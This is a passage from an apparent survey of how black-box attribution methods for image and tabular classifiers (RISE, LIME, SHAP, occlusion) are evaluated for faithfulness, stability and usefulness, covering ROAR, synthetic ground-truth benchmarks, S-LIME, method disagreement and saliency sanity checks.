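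They also measured the advantage of using the same filling for the explanation and the test. When the test filled gaps from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values computed with the same filling had a gain of 0.47, those computed with the least suitable filling had 0.40, and the best white-box method had 0.35. Matching the filling helped, but Shapley values had a higher gain than the best white-box method even without it. However, the mismatched explanations still had a lot in common with the test, because both relied on removing the same 25 superpixels.

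Picard and colleagues dispute that symmetric relevance gain solves the problem. They tested twelve attribution methods with ten fillings and found the measure's rankings as unstable as those of deletion and insertion. They think Blücher and colleagues got steadier results by using fillings that removed less information. Symmetric relevance gain corrects for how much room a filling leaves for improvement, but it doesn't determine which filling is the right substitute for a missing part.

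### Retraining the model

If a network's accuracy collapses when pixels are missing, the cause may be the lost information or the unfamiliar images. Hooker and colleagues tried to separate the two with ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). The procedure has four steps:

1. Explain the model's prediction for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour.
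3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the explanations found the useful pixels.

Retraining a network on images with pixels removed greatly improves its accuracy on them. ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the images were unlike those used in training. In the same kind of test, maps from three common white-box methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

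The drawback of ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one that produced the explanations. If the head is removed from every photograph of a dog, a new classifier can learn to rely on the body and tail, and its accuracy may hardly fall even though the old classifier used the head. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant evidence causes this problem and recommend measuring accuracy at several levels of removal.

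ROAR also needs the training data and an explanation of every image in it. At 8,000 runs per explanation, RISE would take about ten billion runs to explain ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images before retraining could begin. Someone with only query access to a commercial model can't use ROAR.

The shape of the removed area also affects the score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird photograph in a standard collection without using any model to choose the pixels. The retrained network was 71% accurate when they removed scattered pixels, but 28% accurate when they removed one random rectangle. Removing a rectangle lowers accuracy more because neighbouring pixels can no longer make up for the loss. By ROAR's standard, the rectangle is a far better explanation, although neither choice of pixels contains any information about a model.

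Blurring a finished heatmap similarly improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring cannot add information about the model.

Conversely, a precise explanation can get a bad score. If it cuts out a bird-shaped hole, the new network may recognise the bird from the shape of the hole. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) distinguishes this information, which is in the mask itself, from the information in the remaining pixels.

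### Tests with known answers

Researchers can also construct a problem and decide in advance which part of the input should matter. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes a dataset of circles, squares and triangles pasted onto crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The background doesn't help predict the shape, so an accurate network presumably relies on the shape itself.

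The assumption that a model relies on the informative features planted in its data can fail when other features carry redundant evidence. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) describes a test on a table with three informative columns and seven redundant ones. A random forest trained on this table relied more on the redundant columns. When the data had little noise, LIME's top three columns agreed much better with the forest's ranking than with the three planted columns. Scoring LIME against the planted columns would have penalised it for describing the model correctly.

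*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests explanation methods on small neural networks whose weights are set by hand, so the rule each network follows is known and doesn't depend on what it learned from data. The rule might be a weighted sum, a logical OR, or one input column cancelling the effect of another. The tests resemble the unit tests programmers write for single functions, and they revealed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements one method. A method that passes may still fail on a large trained network, but failures on these small networks are easy to trace.

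Even when a model's rule is known exactly, the correct scores depend on how importance is defined. In the dog classifier, the head gets 0 from occlusion, 0.6 as a Shapley value, 0.675 from LIME with equal weights and 0.9 from RISE. All four scores are calculated correctly, so a benchmark's designer has to choose which definition of importance to treat as the truth.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) solves the problem of what to put in place of a removed part by using computer-drawn birds. The program can draw the same bird without its beak or wings, so removing them leaves no grey patch. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) extends this approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series. It defines a part's true importance as the drop in the output when only that part is removed,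 the same formula occlusion uses.

By that definition, every part of the dog has a true importance of 0, and an explanation that gives the head any importance counts as wrong. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report significant limitations in nine widely used methods. Some of the errors could arise because the methods measure a different kind of importance, particularly where one part can replace another.

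### The scoring rule or the rest of the procedure?

Papers usually compare RISE, LIME and SHAP as complete packages, each with its own parts, masks and scoring rule. Pihlgren and Främling took the packages apart and recombined them. Their study, revised in November 2025, covers more than 300 combinations of five choices:

- grid cells or superpixels as parts, with softened edges;
- four ways of choosing the masks;
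- the number of masks;
- five scoring rules, including those of RISE, LIME and SHAP;
- one score for each part or one for each pixel.

The experiments covered the predictions of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, and took close to a billion model runs. A limited check on all 50,000 validation photographs found no significant difference. The tables give the average symmetric relevance gain as a percentage, and higher is better.

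| Masks | LIME's rule | SHAP's rule | RISE's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part removed at a time, up to 50 masks | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 50 random masks | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| 400 random masks | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| 4,000 or 8,000 random masks | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| 4,000 or 8,000 masks, starting with nearly empty and nearly full images | 18.2 | 18.8 | 17.8 |

With thousands of random masks, the three rules perform almost equally well. Choosing the masks differently makes each one 5 to 8 points worse, much more than the difference between the rules. The (last) row's masks are chosen in a way similar to KernelSHAP's usual method, but even SHAP's rule did better with random masks.

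The rules differ most with 50 random masks, where LIME and SHAP fall to 6.8. The likely reason is that the fitted line has 50 unknowns, a coefficient for each of the grid's 49 parts and a constant, and only 50 runs to determine them. The line can then pass through nearly every point, and the coefficients absorb all the interactions that a line cannot represent. RISE instead averages about 25 runs for each part and has no equations to solve. Pihlgren and Främling used plain least squares, so a version of LIME that penalises large coefficients might be less affected. With 400 masks the problem disappears, and LIME's rule is slightly ahead.

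The choice of parts also matters. These figures average over all the ways of choosing masks, including the poor ones:

| Parts and scores | LIME's rule | SHAP's rule | RISE's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, one score per part | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.9 |
| Grid, one score per pixel | 16.5 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Superpixels, one score per part | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| Superpixels, one score per pixel | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

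Switching from a grid to superpixels adds 2 to 3 points when each part has one score, while the rules differ by at most 1.4 points in any row. Giving each pixel its own score, a weighted average of the scores of nearby parts, adds another 1 to 2 points and requires no extra runs of the model. Part of this gain may come from how the test handles ties. When a part has one score, all its pixels are tied, and the test removes tied pixels in an arbitrary order.

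These results weaken many claims that one named method beats another. For example, RISE's inventors attributed LIME's weaker maps to superpixels, but RISE had also used eight times as many model runs. In Pihlgren and Främling's experiment, superpixels improved the results. LIME's scoring rule also did at least as well as RISE's with 400 or more random masks. A fair comparison of two scoring rules must use the same parts, fillings and model runs for both. Comparing complete packages can still help someone choose software, but it can't show which component made the difference.

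The study covers only three older convolutional networks and one measure of quality, and both the explanations and the test fill gaps with an average colour. Its SHAP rule is simplified and weights the runs differently from standard KernelSHAP. The near-tie may not hold for transformers, text or tables.

### Do explanations help people?

Removal tests do not involve people, and Pihlgren and Främling say it is unknown whether explanations with a higher symmetric relevance gain are more useful to people. Controlled studies can measure usefulness by giving explanations to some participants and not to others, but their results are mixed.

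*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) asked 1,150 participants to learn how an image classifier behaves and then predict its answers on new images. Explanations, including occlusion maps, helped people discover that a husky and wolf classifier relied on the background, and learn how another classifier told leaves apart. On a third task, about a classifier's mistakes on ImageNet photographs, no method helped. The husky result is stronger evidence than the original LIME study because the experiment included a control group that saw no explanations.

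*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations with nearly 1,000 participants. People who saw explanations tended to believe the model's predictions even when these were wrong, and the explanations did not help them enough to tell right predictions from wrong ones. The four methods in the study all used the network's internals, but a heatmap from RISE could be persuasive in the same way.

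In *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people and 11 experts to judge whether a classifier's labels were correct. Overall, heatmaps were no more effective than similar photographs from the training data. On a difficult task with dog breeds, people who saw heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone. The heatmaps' automatic evaluation scores correlated poorly with how well people performed using them.

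The most direct evidence on LIME and anchors comes from Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), in which people predicted a model's output before and after studying explanations. On tabular data, LIME raised their accuracy by about 11 percentage points and anchors by about 5, though the gain from anchors could have been chance. On film reviews, neither method had a detectable effect. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them, so satisfaction surveys are a poor substitute for measuring performance.

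A faithful explanation can fail to be useful partly because a removal test checks only how the explanation ranks the parts. For the dog, the ranking head, body, tail, grass gets the best possible score. It would also get the best possible score for a classifier that added 0.6 for the head and 0.15 each for the body and tail. If the head is hidden, the original classifier still outputs 0.9, while the additive one outputs 0.3. A person who has only the heatmap cannot tell which output to expect.

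Usefulness also depends on the task and on what the person already knows. A map that correctly highlights a fox's face shows where the evidence is, but not what about the face led the classifier to choose the wrong species. A map is more helpful when the location itself is surprising, as with snow behind a husky. Pihlgren and Främling also suspect that people read large regions, smooth heatmaps and thin edges differently, in ways that most automatic measures ignore.

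## Why explanations change: seeds, settings, inputs and architectures

An explanation may change because of different random masks, different user settings, a slight change in the input, or a different model architecture. A change caused only by the random masks is always an error, since the model, the input and the question have stayed the same. Different settings, however, may change the question, and a different input or model may change the correct answer.

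### Random masks

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, measured how often LIME repeats its results. (Their method is unrelated to the similarly named s-LIME, which drew attention to the problem with narrow kernels.) They trained a random forest of 500 trees to distinguish benign from malignant breast tumours using 30 measurements, then ran LIME 100 times on one case. Each run used 1,000 samples and selected five measurements. Only three measurements appeared consistently, and their order changed between runs.

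Part of the variation is sampling error. For the dog on the lawn, LIME with equal weights gives the body an exact coefficient of 0.225. The typical error is 0.045 with 100 random masks and 0.014 with 1,000.

Lasso makes such errors more visible when LIME uses it to shorten the explanation. It selects features one at a time, each time taking the one that correlates most strongly with whatever the formula has not yet explained. A small error can reverse a close choice, and the feature that loses may not appear in the explanation at all. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that is exactly linear:

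output = x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃

Ordinary regression would recover the three coefficients exactly, because the output contains no noise. But with 1,000 samples, Lasso selected x₃ before x₂ in about 20% of runs. In those runs, a user who asked for the top two features would have got the wrong pair.

### Making LIME repeatable

S-LIME keeps drawing samples until a repeat of the analysis would probably make the same selections. It works as follows.

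1. Draw n samples, run the model on them and start Lasso.
2. At each selection, find the two leading candidates and compute their correlations with the unexplained part of the output, c₁ and c₂.
3. Accept the leader if c₁ − c₂ > z · √(2s²/n). Here s² measures how much the difference between the candidates varies from sample to sample, and z is 1.645 for a 5% risk of a reversal. The 2 is there because the repeat would have a sampling error of its own.
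4. If the gap is too small, estimate how many samples would settle the choice, draw them and start again.

If 1,000 samples give a gap of only 0.8 times the square root in step 3, the program needs about 1,000 × (1.645/0.8)², or 4,200, samples.

Zhou and colleagues ran each method 20 times per case and compared the lists of five features. The table gives the average overlap, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists that share four of their five features score 0.67.

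| Model | LIME, 1,000 samples | S-LIME | S-LIME's sample limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, breast tumours | 0.59 | 0.85 | 10,000 |
| Support vector machine, breast tumours | 0.18 | 0.67 | 100,000 |
| Recurrent network, first sepsis patient | 0.26 | 1.00 | 100,000 |
| Recurrent network, second sepsis patient | 0.18 | 0.78 | 100,000 |

The same number of samples can therefore be nearly enough for one model and far too few for another. Most of the improvement comes from using more samples, up to 100 times as many, and the test helps by estimating how many are needed.

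The sample limit is necessary because some features are tied. The dog's body and tail have equal coefficients, so no number of samples can determine which should come second. Reporting the tie would be better than consistently picking one of them.

Fixing the random seed makes every run identical, but each run repeats whatever error that seed produced. DLIME, another deterministic version that Zhou and colleagues describe, replaces the artificial samples with existing training data, which it groups by similarity. This requires access to the training data, and the explanation may be poor if few training cases resemble the input. If the input has few parts, the user can avoid sampling by running every mask, which means only 128 masks for seven table columns.

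Another approach is to report the size of the variation rather than reduce it. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which use Bayesian regression to give each score a range of plausible values. With 100 masks, the dog's body would get a coefficient of 0.225 with a 95% range of roughly 0.14 to 0.31. A user could then see that the body and tail are too close to rank.

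More samples would narrow that range, but they would not make a linear formula fit the dog classifier. S-LIME, deterministic sampling and error bars don't correct this misfit either, or any bias from how the program fills in the removed parts of the input. Zhou and colleagues warn that a short linear formula may not suit a recurrent network like their sepsis model.

### Settings that matter even without sampling error

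Suppose a sentiment model adds 0.2 to a film review's score if the review contains "moving", and 0.6 if it contains "superb", "brilliant" or both. One review contains all three words and scores 0.8. There are only eight ways to keep or delete the three words, so LIME can run them all, which removes sampling error entirely. These are its coefficients:

| Kernel | "moving" | "superb" | "brilliant" |
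|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| σ = 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

"Moving" ranks last with equal weights and first with the narrower kernels. If the user treats "superb" and "brilliant" as one part, that part gets 0.6 and ranks first at every kernel width.

The explanation also depends on what replaces a removed word. Suppose the program inserts a blank token instead of deleting the word, and the model, which never saw this token in training, lowers the score by 0.1 for each blank. Every coefficient then rises by 0.1, so even a word the model ignores, such as "the", gets 0.1. Running more masks would not help, because all eight results above are already exact.

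Users who change the kernel width or the choice of parts are asking a different question about the model. The kernel width determines whether the question is about small edits to the review or drastic ones, and the choice of parts determines whether it is about single words or praise as a whole. A change in the result is a fault only if the user mistakes the answer to one question for the answer to another. The extra 0.1 from the blank token is harder to justify, because hardly anyone wants to know how a model reacts to a token it has never seen.

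Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, found the same effect in trained models. They generated data with eight features and used a decision tree to divide the data into six regions. In each region, a different linear rule based on three features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one case from each region. LIME mostly selected the features that the decision tree used to divide the data, and often missed those that determined the label within the region.

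For one case, Zhang and colleagues then drew the samples ten times closer to the input, and LIME picked out the three features of the local rule. Both results can be right. Over a wide area the dividing features matter most, because they determine which rule applies, while close to the input only the local rule matters.

OptiLIME, which Zhou and colleagues also discuss, selects a kernel width by trading stability against how well the formula fits the model. This may be a sensible compromise, but it means that the algorithm's technical requirements determine how large a neighbourhood the explanation covers.

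### Nearby inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that similar inputs should have similar explanations. If E(x) is the list of attribution scores for input x, their measure of instability is

L(x) = largest value of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

over all inputs x′ within a small distance of x. The double bars stand for straight-line distance. This is a *local Lipschitz* estimate, after the mathematical term for a limit on how fast a function can change. Suppose two loan applicants differ by 0.05 on the model's scale and have attributions of (0.6, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.2). The attributions are 0.14 apart, so the ratio is about 2.8.

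A related measure, *max-sensitivity*, is the largest change in the explanation within the neighbourhood, not divided by the distance between the inputs. Neither has a natural threshold for "stable", so they are mainly useful for comparing methods under the same conditions.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first compared explanations of two classifiers on an artificial dataset with two features. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier, but their explanations for a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. The researchers then searched several standard datasets for the nearby input that changed the explanation most. In housing data, they found two almost identical cases with clearly different explanations. When they added slight noise to a handwritten digit, the classifier's probability barely changed, but the LIME and occlusion maps changed a lot.

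"On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods" concludes that black-box perturbation methods are more prone to instability than gradient methods. It compares explanations of an input and a slightly changed copy, dividing the difference between the explanations by the difference between the inputs. It does not mention using the same random masks for both inputs, which could matter a great deal. If sampling error alone moves LIME's scores by 0.05 and the inputs are 0.01 apart, the ratio is 5 even when the exact explanations are identical. For images, a little noise can also shift the superpixel boundaries, so the two explanations may score different parts of the image.

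The altered inputs should also be plausible. Otherwise, a stability test may measure how the explanation behaves on cases that never occur. Adding a little noise to a column for sex or type of offence produces a meaningless value, so for such data Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared only real cases. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, instead generate new rows that resemble the observed data.

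#### When the explanation should change

An explanation should sometimes change between neighbouring inputs. For example, a credit model might use income for applicants under 40 and savings for everyone else. Two applicants, aged 39 and 40, have the same income and savings, and both score 0.7. Replacing their incomes with a typical value would change only the younger applicant's score, while replacing their savings would change only the older applicant's. Giving the same explanation for both scores would therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

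Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise this objection themselves. They suggest that someone debugging a model should want to see every influence, including ones that appear for one input but not for a similar one, while someone using the model to learn about the world should want the influences that stay the same. For learning about the world, they think the explanation may even need to be more stable than the model.

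Comparing the scores v(S) can help tell the two situations apart. An exact RISE score is an average of values of v, and a Shapley value is an average of differences between pairs of them. If no v(S) changes by more than 0.01 between two inputs with the same parts, no exact RISE score can change by more than 0.01, and no exact Shapley value by more than 0.02. A larger change must come from sampling error, different parts, or a real change in how the model responds to some of the altered copies. Those copies may be off-distribution, so the user may not care about even a real change.

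Mathematical guarantees of stability accordingly depend on the model. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, derived such guarantees for SHAP and RISE from the smoothness of the model being explained. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives a simple limit for a version of LIME that adds random noise to the input instead of removing parts:

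L ≤ steepest slope of the model / (2σ)

where σ is the size of the noise. If the steepest slope is 2 and σ is 0.5, moving the input by 0.01 changes the exact explanation by at most 0.02. Doubling σ halves this limit, but the explanation then describes a wider area around the input, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

### Architectures

In August 2026, *Does Explainability Transfer?* compared 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers. One was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and the other seven were vision transformers of various designs, some with convolutional parts. The researchers used the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs throughout and estimated max-sensitivity from three slightly altered copies of each.

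The table shows the lowest and highest average max-sensitivity across the eight networks for the three black-box methods and Grad-CAM. The last column shows how concentrated the maps are. A value near 0 means the map is almost uniform.

| Method | Max-sensitivity (lower is steadier) | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.19 to 0.44 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| Occlusion | 0.71 to 1.45 | 0.37 to 0.51 |
| LIME | 1.27 to 3.18 | 0.76 to 0.90 |
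| Grad-CAM | 0.18 to 1.94 | 0.34 to 0.75 |

RISE was stable on all eight networks. Among the methods that work on all of them, it had the best average rank for stability, and its lead over LIME was statistically significant. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's earlier conclusion that perturbation methods are less stable than gradient methods therefore does not extend to RISE, which they had not tested. Grad-CAM was as stable as RISE on some networks and about ten times less stable on others.

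The steadier black-box methods produced flatter maps. RISE's maps may be flat partly because its formula adds the same mean score to every pixel. This explanation is uncertain because the researchers say they rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1, which should have removed that constant. They also list RISE, but not LIME, among the methods that used a fixed random seed, so LIME's figures may include sampling error as well as its response to the altered photographs.

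The benchmark also used the pointing game to test whether a method that does well on one architecture does well on another. The average correlation between the methods' rankings on different networks was only 0.35. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, one of the newer transformers, it was 0.17. LIME, for example, beat RISE by 0.94 to 0.82 on ResNet-50 but lost by 0.80 to 0.92 on the smaller EfficientViT-B1. A random pixel would score about 0.6.

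Good performance on ResNet-50 is therefore little reason to expect an explanation method to do well on a newer network. But the 0.35 applies only to the pointing game and doesn't measure whether stability rankings carry over between networks.

The experiment has other limits. The networks ranged from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so differences in size may explain some of the apparent effect of architecture. The main results come from a single random seed, and a few extreme images dominate some of the averages. The results also depend on implementation. When the researchers reran Grad-CAM on 100 images with their own code and a different internal layer, its max-sensitivity on the transformer ViT-B/16 was 0.27 instead of 1.94.

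### Stable and wrong

Attention rollout, a white-box method that traces the flow of attention through a transformer, was the most stable method in the benchmark. Its max-sensitivity was 0.09 on ViT-B/16, the only network it could run on. But its maps were nearly flat, and its pointing game score of 0.64 was barely better than chance. A program that returned the same map for every photograph would have a max-sensitivity of 0 without running the model.

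A method can also make the same error on every run. If grey patches always push a classifier towards "maze", thousands of masks will produce a smooth, repeatable map of that effect. The benchmark's main faithfulness measure could not distinguish between the methods, so the benchmark provides no evidence that RISE's stable explanations were also faithful.

*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and a third method on logistic regression and naive Bayes classifiers, which are simple enough that each feature's true contribution can be calculated. LIME's explanations were the least stable of the three but also the most accurate.

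Even so, people often trust an explanation because it is stable. Zhang and colleagues had no access to COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, so they trained a random forest to imitate it. LIME selected the same features, including race and age, in repeated runs and for two different defendants, and they considered these explanations trustworthy partly for that reason. The repeated runs rule out sampling error as the reason race appeared, but they can't show that LIME described the forest correctly, let alone that COMPAS itself uses race. The result justifies further investigation of the tool, which Zhang and colleagues call for, but no stronger conclusion.

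### When methods disagree

People who use several methods to explain the same prediction often get conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. 22 said they almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities. They cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs.

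Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Suppose two methods explain a loan decision and list their top four features:

- Method A: income (+), debts (−), age (+), savings (+)
- Method B: income (+), debts (+), savings (+), job (+)

| Measure | What must match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | The feature is on both lists | 3 of 4 |
| Rank agreement | The feature has the same position | 2 of 4 |
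| Sign agreement | The feature has the same sign | 2 of 4 |
| Signed rank agreement | Position and sign both match | 1 of 4 |

Users can also choose any set of features and compute the ordinary rank correlation between the two methods' rankings, or the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

They applied these measures to LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on tables, news texts and photographs. They increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably, so sampling error probably caused little of the disagreement. On the news texts, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On the photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

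Some of the agreement would occur by chance. One of the tables had seven columns, and the researchers compared the top five. Two random selections of five columns would share 71% of them on average. For the news texts, where the top 11 words were a quarter of a typical text, the figure is 25%. Feature agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the level expected by chance.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*, Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan compared LIME, RISE and SHAP on 56 mammograms. On average, any two of the methods shared only 20% to 30% of their most important pixels, and all three shared less than 10%. Each method divided the images differently, so the disagreement does not come from the scoring rules alone. Two radiologists rated the explanations for ten of the mammograms, and none fully agreed with their own opinion. These ratings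 measure how well the explanations agree with medical knowledge, not how faithful they are to the model.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When KernelSHAP was one of the options, participants chose it about two-thirds of the time. Participants commonly said that they chose a method because it had better theory behind it or was more recent, because its explanation matched their intuition, or because LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Choosing by intuition is risky because explanations that reveal a fault, such as a wolf classifier's reliance on snow, are often surprising.

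The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of responses described either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way to resolve disagreements. It comes from only 14 people who had encountered the problem in their own work. Seven used personal rules, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was. The sample is too small for the figure to describe the profession, but strikingly few of these experienced users had a test they could apply.

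*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This could spare a company awkward questions, and if the training also makes a model's behaviour simpler, the model may be easier to explain. But only the model's developer can train it this way, and agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are right once the model has been trained to produce it.

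### Every explanation has a neighbourhood

The methods disagree for a mathematical reason that better software cannot remove. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that eight methods, including occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP but not RISE, all fit a linear formula to the model around the input. They differ in which altered inputs they use and how they measure the formula's error.

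Han and colleagues then proved a *no free lunch theorem*. For a given model, let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear formula can achieve over all inputs. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is always another where its worst error is at least d. By the definition of d, every linear formula is wrong by at least d on some input, so its worst error is at least d in any neighbourhood that contains that input.

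For the dog, the formula with the smallest worst error is

0.6 · head + 0.3 · body + 0.3 · tail

It predicts 0.6 for the body and tail together, when the classifier gives 0.9, and 1.2 for the whole dog, when the classifier again gives 0.9. Its largest error is 0.3, and no other linear formula has a smaller one. Existing methods each do better than this somewhere and worse elsewhere:

| Method | Where its formula is exact | Its largest error |
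|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (always predicts 0.9) | Full image and copies with one part missing | 0.9, for example with only the body visible |
| KernelSHAP | Full image and empty image | 0.6, with only the body and tail visible |

If the model is linear, d is 0 and one linear formula can match it everywhere. Han and colleagues use this to check explanation methods, since a method should be able to recover a linear model. The check can identify bad methods, but not which method suits a complicated model.

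The theorem implies that, for complicated models, the best method depends on which altered inputs the user cares about. Someone worried about small edits to a loan application needs a formula that fits nearby cases, while someone asking what a classifier could do with half an image needs one that fits half-masked images. The user can then generate new masks of the relevant kind and compare each explanation's predictions with the model's output. Han and colleagues recommend keeping these masks separate from those used to fit the formula, a standard precaution in machine learning that they had not found in any version of LIME.

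## Why explanations can be generic, and what more access buys

Even an exact and repeatable explanation can fit models that behave differently. The dog classifier, with its either-or rule, has the same Shapley values as a model that adds 0.6 for the head and 0.15 each for the body and tail. Another additive model, with 0.675 for the head and 0.225 each for the body and tail, has the same RISE scores as the dog classifier, and the same LIME coefficients when LIME weights its samples equally.

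| Parts kept | Original classifier | Adds 0.6, 0.15, 0.15 | Adds 0.675, 0.225, 0.225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.675 |
| Body | 0 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| Head and body | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Body and tail | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Head, body and tail | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.125 |

An explanation is *generic* to the extent that models with different outputs share it. Using two methods would separate these three models, since RISE gives the first additive model different scores and SHAP gives the second one different values. But some models get the same scores from every method. Suppose someone alters the original classifier only for pictures that show exactly two of the four parts:

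| Parts kept | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Head and body | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Head and tail | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Head and grass | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Body and tail | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Body and grass | 0 | 0.1 |
| Tail and grass | 0 | 0.1 |

Each part occurs in three of these pairs, and the changes to those three add up to zero. RISE, LIME and SHAP give pictures with the same number of parts the same weight, so the changes cancel out. Occlusion never uses pictures with only two parts. All four methods therefore give the same scores for the altered classifier as for the original, whatever LIME's kernel width. The grass still gets a Shapley value of 0, although it now affects the output. The interaction score for the body and tail does change, falling from 0.45 to 0.25.

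An attribution loses information because it summarises the outputs for all 2^M possible masks of M parts in only M numbers. On a 7-by-7 grid, 49 scores summarise about 5.6 × 10^14 outputs. For the four parts of the dog photograph, the four Shapley values and the score of the empty picture put only five conditions on 16 outputs, which leaves 11 numbers free to vary.

If the model is additive, M scores and a constant describe all its outputs, so information is lost only when inputs interact. Real models are also far more regular than an arbitrary table of outputs, so 5.6 × 10^14 greatly overstates the number of independent facts about a typical classifier.

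### Where, but not what or how

Two models that give the same output for every masked copy of an input get the same explanation, even if one is a transformer and the other a list of stored answers. This is reasonable if the user only cares about those copies, but the two models may respond differently to other inputs.

For instance, one classifier might recognise the dog's head by its fur and another by the shape of its ears. Both would score 0.9 whenever the head is visible, so both would produce the same heatmap, but their scores would differ for a freshly shorn dog. Masks remove the fur and the ears together, so no number of masks can show which one a classifier uses, just as removing superpixels could not show that a classifier relied on a photograph's sepia tone. A user who suspected the fur could recolour it and query the model again, but the heatmap gives no reason to suspect the fur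 more than the ears.

The way a method summarises its outputs can hide further differences. You (2026), in *DECAF*, compares an input with a copy in which one thing has changed, such as the background. The program reveals both gradually, starting from the same blank image, and records the difference between the two outputs at each stage. Three sequences of differences might be:

| Differences as the images appear | Sum of sizes | Interpretation |
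|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.8 | Evidence: agrees with the final difference |
| −0.3, −0.1, 0.4 | 0.8 | Half contradiction: the early differences oppose the final one |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0 | 0.8 | Fragility: the effect disappears in the complete images |

A method that records only the total size of the response would treat these as equal. You tested the distinction on 72 image classifiers, choosing cases with nearly equal totals but different behaviour in separate tests. The largest of the three components matched the observed behaviour in 96.4% of cases, while the total alone matched it in 35.0%, about the same as guessing among three options. DECAF needs only 18 forward passes per image and no access to the model's internals, so a better summary can sometimes make a black-box explanation less generic with little computation. However, the user must supply the changed copy or a way to make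 it, and the results depend on how the program reveals the images.

### Does the explanation depend on the model?

An explanation would be completely generic if it looked the same whatever the model had learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this. One replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the new heatmaps with the original. The other trains a second network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

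Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed when the network's weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map even when all the weights were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a trained model. A map can therefore trace a bird neatly without containing any information about why a network recognised it.

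With integrated gradients, the bird's outline remained visible after several parts of the network had been given random weights, but the signs of the pixel scores changed almost at once. Someone comparing the pictures by eye could easily have missed the sign changes.

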